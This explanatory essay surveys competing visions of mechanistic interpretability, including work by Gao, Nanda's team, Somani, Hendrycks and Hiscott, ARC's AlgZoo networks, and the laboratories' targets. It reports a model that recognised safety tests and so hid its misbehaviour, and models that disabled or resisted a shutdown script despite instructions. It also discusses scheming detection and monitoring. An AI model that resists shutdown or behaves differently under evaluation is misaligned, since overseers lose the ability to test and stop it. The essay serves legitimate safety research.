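Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models, thinks researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He argues for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which he presents as a personal view. If a developer adjusts a model until it behaves as intended but doesn't know why the change worked, they can't tell when the change will stop working. Gao compares this to fixing broken software by toggling settings that sound relevant. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that carries over to them, or at least lets researchers see in advance that a safety method will fail.

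He also thinks that people often can't tell what a model is doing from its behaviour alone, for instance whether it is scheming (secretly working against its developers). A programmer who prints out a few values at a time learns little from each attempt, but may discover several wrong assumptions at once with a proper debugger.

Gao proposes two kinds of test for full understanding, though he has no watertight definition of it. One replaces a model's activations with those predicted from written explanations, as Paulo and Belrose did, and checks whether the model works as well as before. The other uses causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. He says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

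As evidence of progress, he compares the circuit for names with the newer sparse circuits. The name circuit's 26 heads contain 1,664 channels, while the sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the sparse circuits come from models that Gao's team trained to be readable, which he acknowledges makes the comparison harder. Neurons picked at random from those models are also much less readable than the ones in the circuits.

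### The pragmatic aim

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share this goal but gave it up during 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team proposes judging research by proxy tasks. These are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team advises developing complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

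This advice comes partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations, but they couldn't tell from a lower error what the autoencoder was good for. They learned more by trying autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a particular person or place.

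Their main example of useful partial understanding concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested for misbehaviour before release. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

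Nanda's team notes that if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad conduct instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but a fuller account of the direction would make it easier to rule out.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Nanda's team accepts successful prediction of an intervention's effect as a proxy task, and wouldn't stop all work on complete reverse engineering. But they want to judge that work by its practical results, whereas Gao would also count a more rigorous circuit as progress even if it has no use yet.

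### Debugging on a bounded set of inputs

Neel Somani proposes a standard called debuggability, which has three steps. Researchers first locate the mechanism behind a fault and look for counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the mechanism is active without the fault, or the reverse. They then change the mechanism so that the fault disappears and nothing else gets worse on a specified set of inputs. Finally, they prove both results for every input in the set.

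The two-neuron network for |*x*| shows what such a proof involves. Suppose a repairer replaces P with the program that passes only positive numbers, and wants a guarantee for every input from −10 to 10. If *x* is zero or more, the program gives *x* and N gives 0. If *x* is negative, the program gives 0 and N gives −*x*. The output is therefore right for every input in the range. With the plain wire in place of P, the proof fails because negative inputs give *x* − *x* = 0.

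Somani compares this with ordinary software. Nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash, but programmers can prove that one of its routines never misuses memory. Such a guarantee is useful to someone repairing a network because it rules out side effects within the chosen set, while testing a sample could miss some.

A proof that a repair works on every input in a set is hard to obtain for a large model. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and standard attention is particularly difficult for verification tools. The set of inputs also has to be defined exactly. This is easy for numbers between −10 and 10 and possible for sentences built from a template, but nobody has an exact definition of "requests for medical advice". A repair certified on templates could still fail in conversation.

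### Whether large networks divide into parts

All three proposals assume that a network has mechanisms to find. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that looking for them is a useful way to study large models. They argue that such models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

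A good argument against a short explanation of a whole model is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. The argument is weaker against a long explanation made up of separate parts. If the model does separate into parts, a repairer needs to read only the explanation of the relevant one.

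Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointing results. In one, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Chris Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability has led to real improvements, including better language-model architectures inspired by induction heads. These improvements show that the research can be useful, though designing a better model is different from repairing an existing one.

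Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that studying individual components must reveal little, because models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. Self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for the missing ones, could also explain this, and a component can have a specific function even if others can take it over.

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a more direct test. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple tasks to see how fully anyone could understand a network. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

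| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC calculated from the weights of the smallest of these networks that it should make about one error in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. The largest network has 16 neurons, and five of them form a nearly separate circuit. Two of the five keep track of the largest number so far. After the inputs 3 and 5, one holds 3, the previous maximum, and the other holds 2, the amount by which 5 exceeds it. If the next input is 4, they change to 5 and 0.

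Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't separate them in this way. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one.

This result supports the sceptics in one respect, because even a network small enough to print on a page can be only partly divided into separate components. It also counts against their broader claim, since a person can state exactly what the five neurons do. The weight-sparse models, which appeared after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, suggest that training can make the divisions much clearer, though it takes a lot of computation.

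Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was the same general kind of intervention, so the pragmatists' best example also supports the method the sceptics prefer.

### What a small remainder can hold

An explanation can recover 98% of a model's performance and still leave out everything that makes the model excellent. Suppose guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, a mediocre model reaches 2.1 and an excellent one reaches 2.0. The excellent model improves on guessing by 5.0 and the mediocre one by 4.9, which is 98% as much. An explanation of the excellent model could therefore score 98% by accounting only for what the mediocre model can also do.

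Researchers debated how much of a network must be understood in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, when GPT-4 was a leading model. One participant estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would account only for performance at the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The explained part might then contain only harmless abilities. By this rough calculation, an explanation would have to recover about 99% of the model's performance.

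Another participant replied that GPT-4 is probably not slightly better than GPT-3.5 everywhere. Most of its advantage may come from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, and researchers could study those directly. Some of the missing performance might also be a side effect of the ablation rather than a gap in the explanation. The first side saw no reason to assume this, because a wrong explanation would also lower the score.

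Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in the circuit for names. Researchers had explained it as suppressing the copying of earlier words. Restricting the head to roughly that function kept 77% of its effect on ordinary text, while restricting it to a more specific version kept 30% to 40%. A participant in the discussion recalled that when those researchers looked at cases outside their definition, they mostly found variants of the same behaviour. Much of this head's remaining effect may therefore come from similar behaviour.

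Evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests the opposite. Nanda's team notes that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error wasn't just noise. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a disguised malware request, the information a safety researcher most wanted was also in the error terms.

The unexplained parts of a network can undermine the explanation of even a single behaviour. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that answering one question about a model with certainty also requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Self-repair and negative heads make this difficult in practice.

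Gao and the sceptics both treat the unexplained part of a network as a serious problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that simplifying a model loses its rare cases first, and that these are often the dangerous ones. They conclude that researchers should stop relying on such explanations, while Gao concludes that researchers need better ones. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, since too much will remain unexplained.

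### Whether a repair needs a full account

Nanda's team corrected one fault without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

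This is good evidence that some repairs need no account of the network's components. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Gao worries that a fix found without understanding the mechanism may not work on a different model, and this one didn't always work. The example doesn't show that a mechanistic explanation would have carried over better. Nanda's team could only guess at the cause, because outsiders can't inspect those models' weights.

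Editing a fact in a network often leaves related answers unchanged, which suggests that a repairer needs to know more than where the fault is. To predict where a change should spread, the repairer must also know which other parts of the network use the same information, which is still far less than a complete account of the network.

### What the laboratories are aiming for

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for the company in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The company hoped to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). This target is difficult to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant known faults in a model and count how many a method finds, but natural faults may be harder to detect.

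Anthropic's interpretability team still aims to explain how language models behave. It describes its early work as mapping mechanisms and says it now increasingly applies its methods to real models, for example by translating their activations into text. In May 2026, Anthropic set a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to use interpretability findings in its model assessments by 1 October and to test its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models by the same date. On 19 October, it reported that all its recent system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than planned, and it retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals work best.

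Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less hopeful about complete explanations. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI has mainly pursued chain-of-thought monitoring, though Pachocki reports that it can rely on this less and less. He sees promise in combining it with monitors that read activations. Gao's team at OpenAI still has the more ambitious goal of training a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Gao suggests an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a milestone.

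ARC has set the most exact target, using its 432-parameter network. Testing that network on 1,000 random lists would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The challenge is to estimate accuracy equally well by reasoning from the weights, with the same amount of computation. To keep a lucky guess from counting, ARC suggests averaging the error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

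ARC's stricter definition of full understanding measures surprise in bits. Checking something that could have gone either way, such as whether a weight is positive, adds one bit. For the 10-parameter network, 14 bits came from the signs and sizes of weights, 4 from comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 from two pairs that were equal to within about one part in 2,000. An explanation is complete if its total surprise, plus any that remains about the network's accuracy, is no more than the bits of selection that training applied. ARC thinks its 40-bit explanation plausibly meets this standard. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider even the easier challenge a major breakthrough, although large language models can easily do the network's task.
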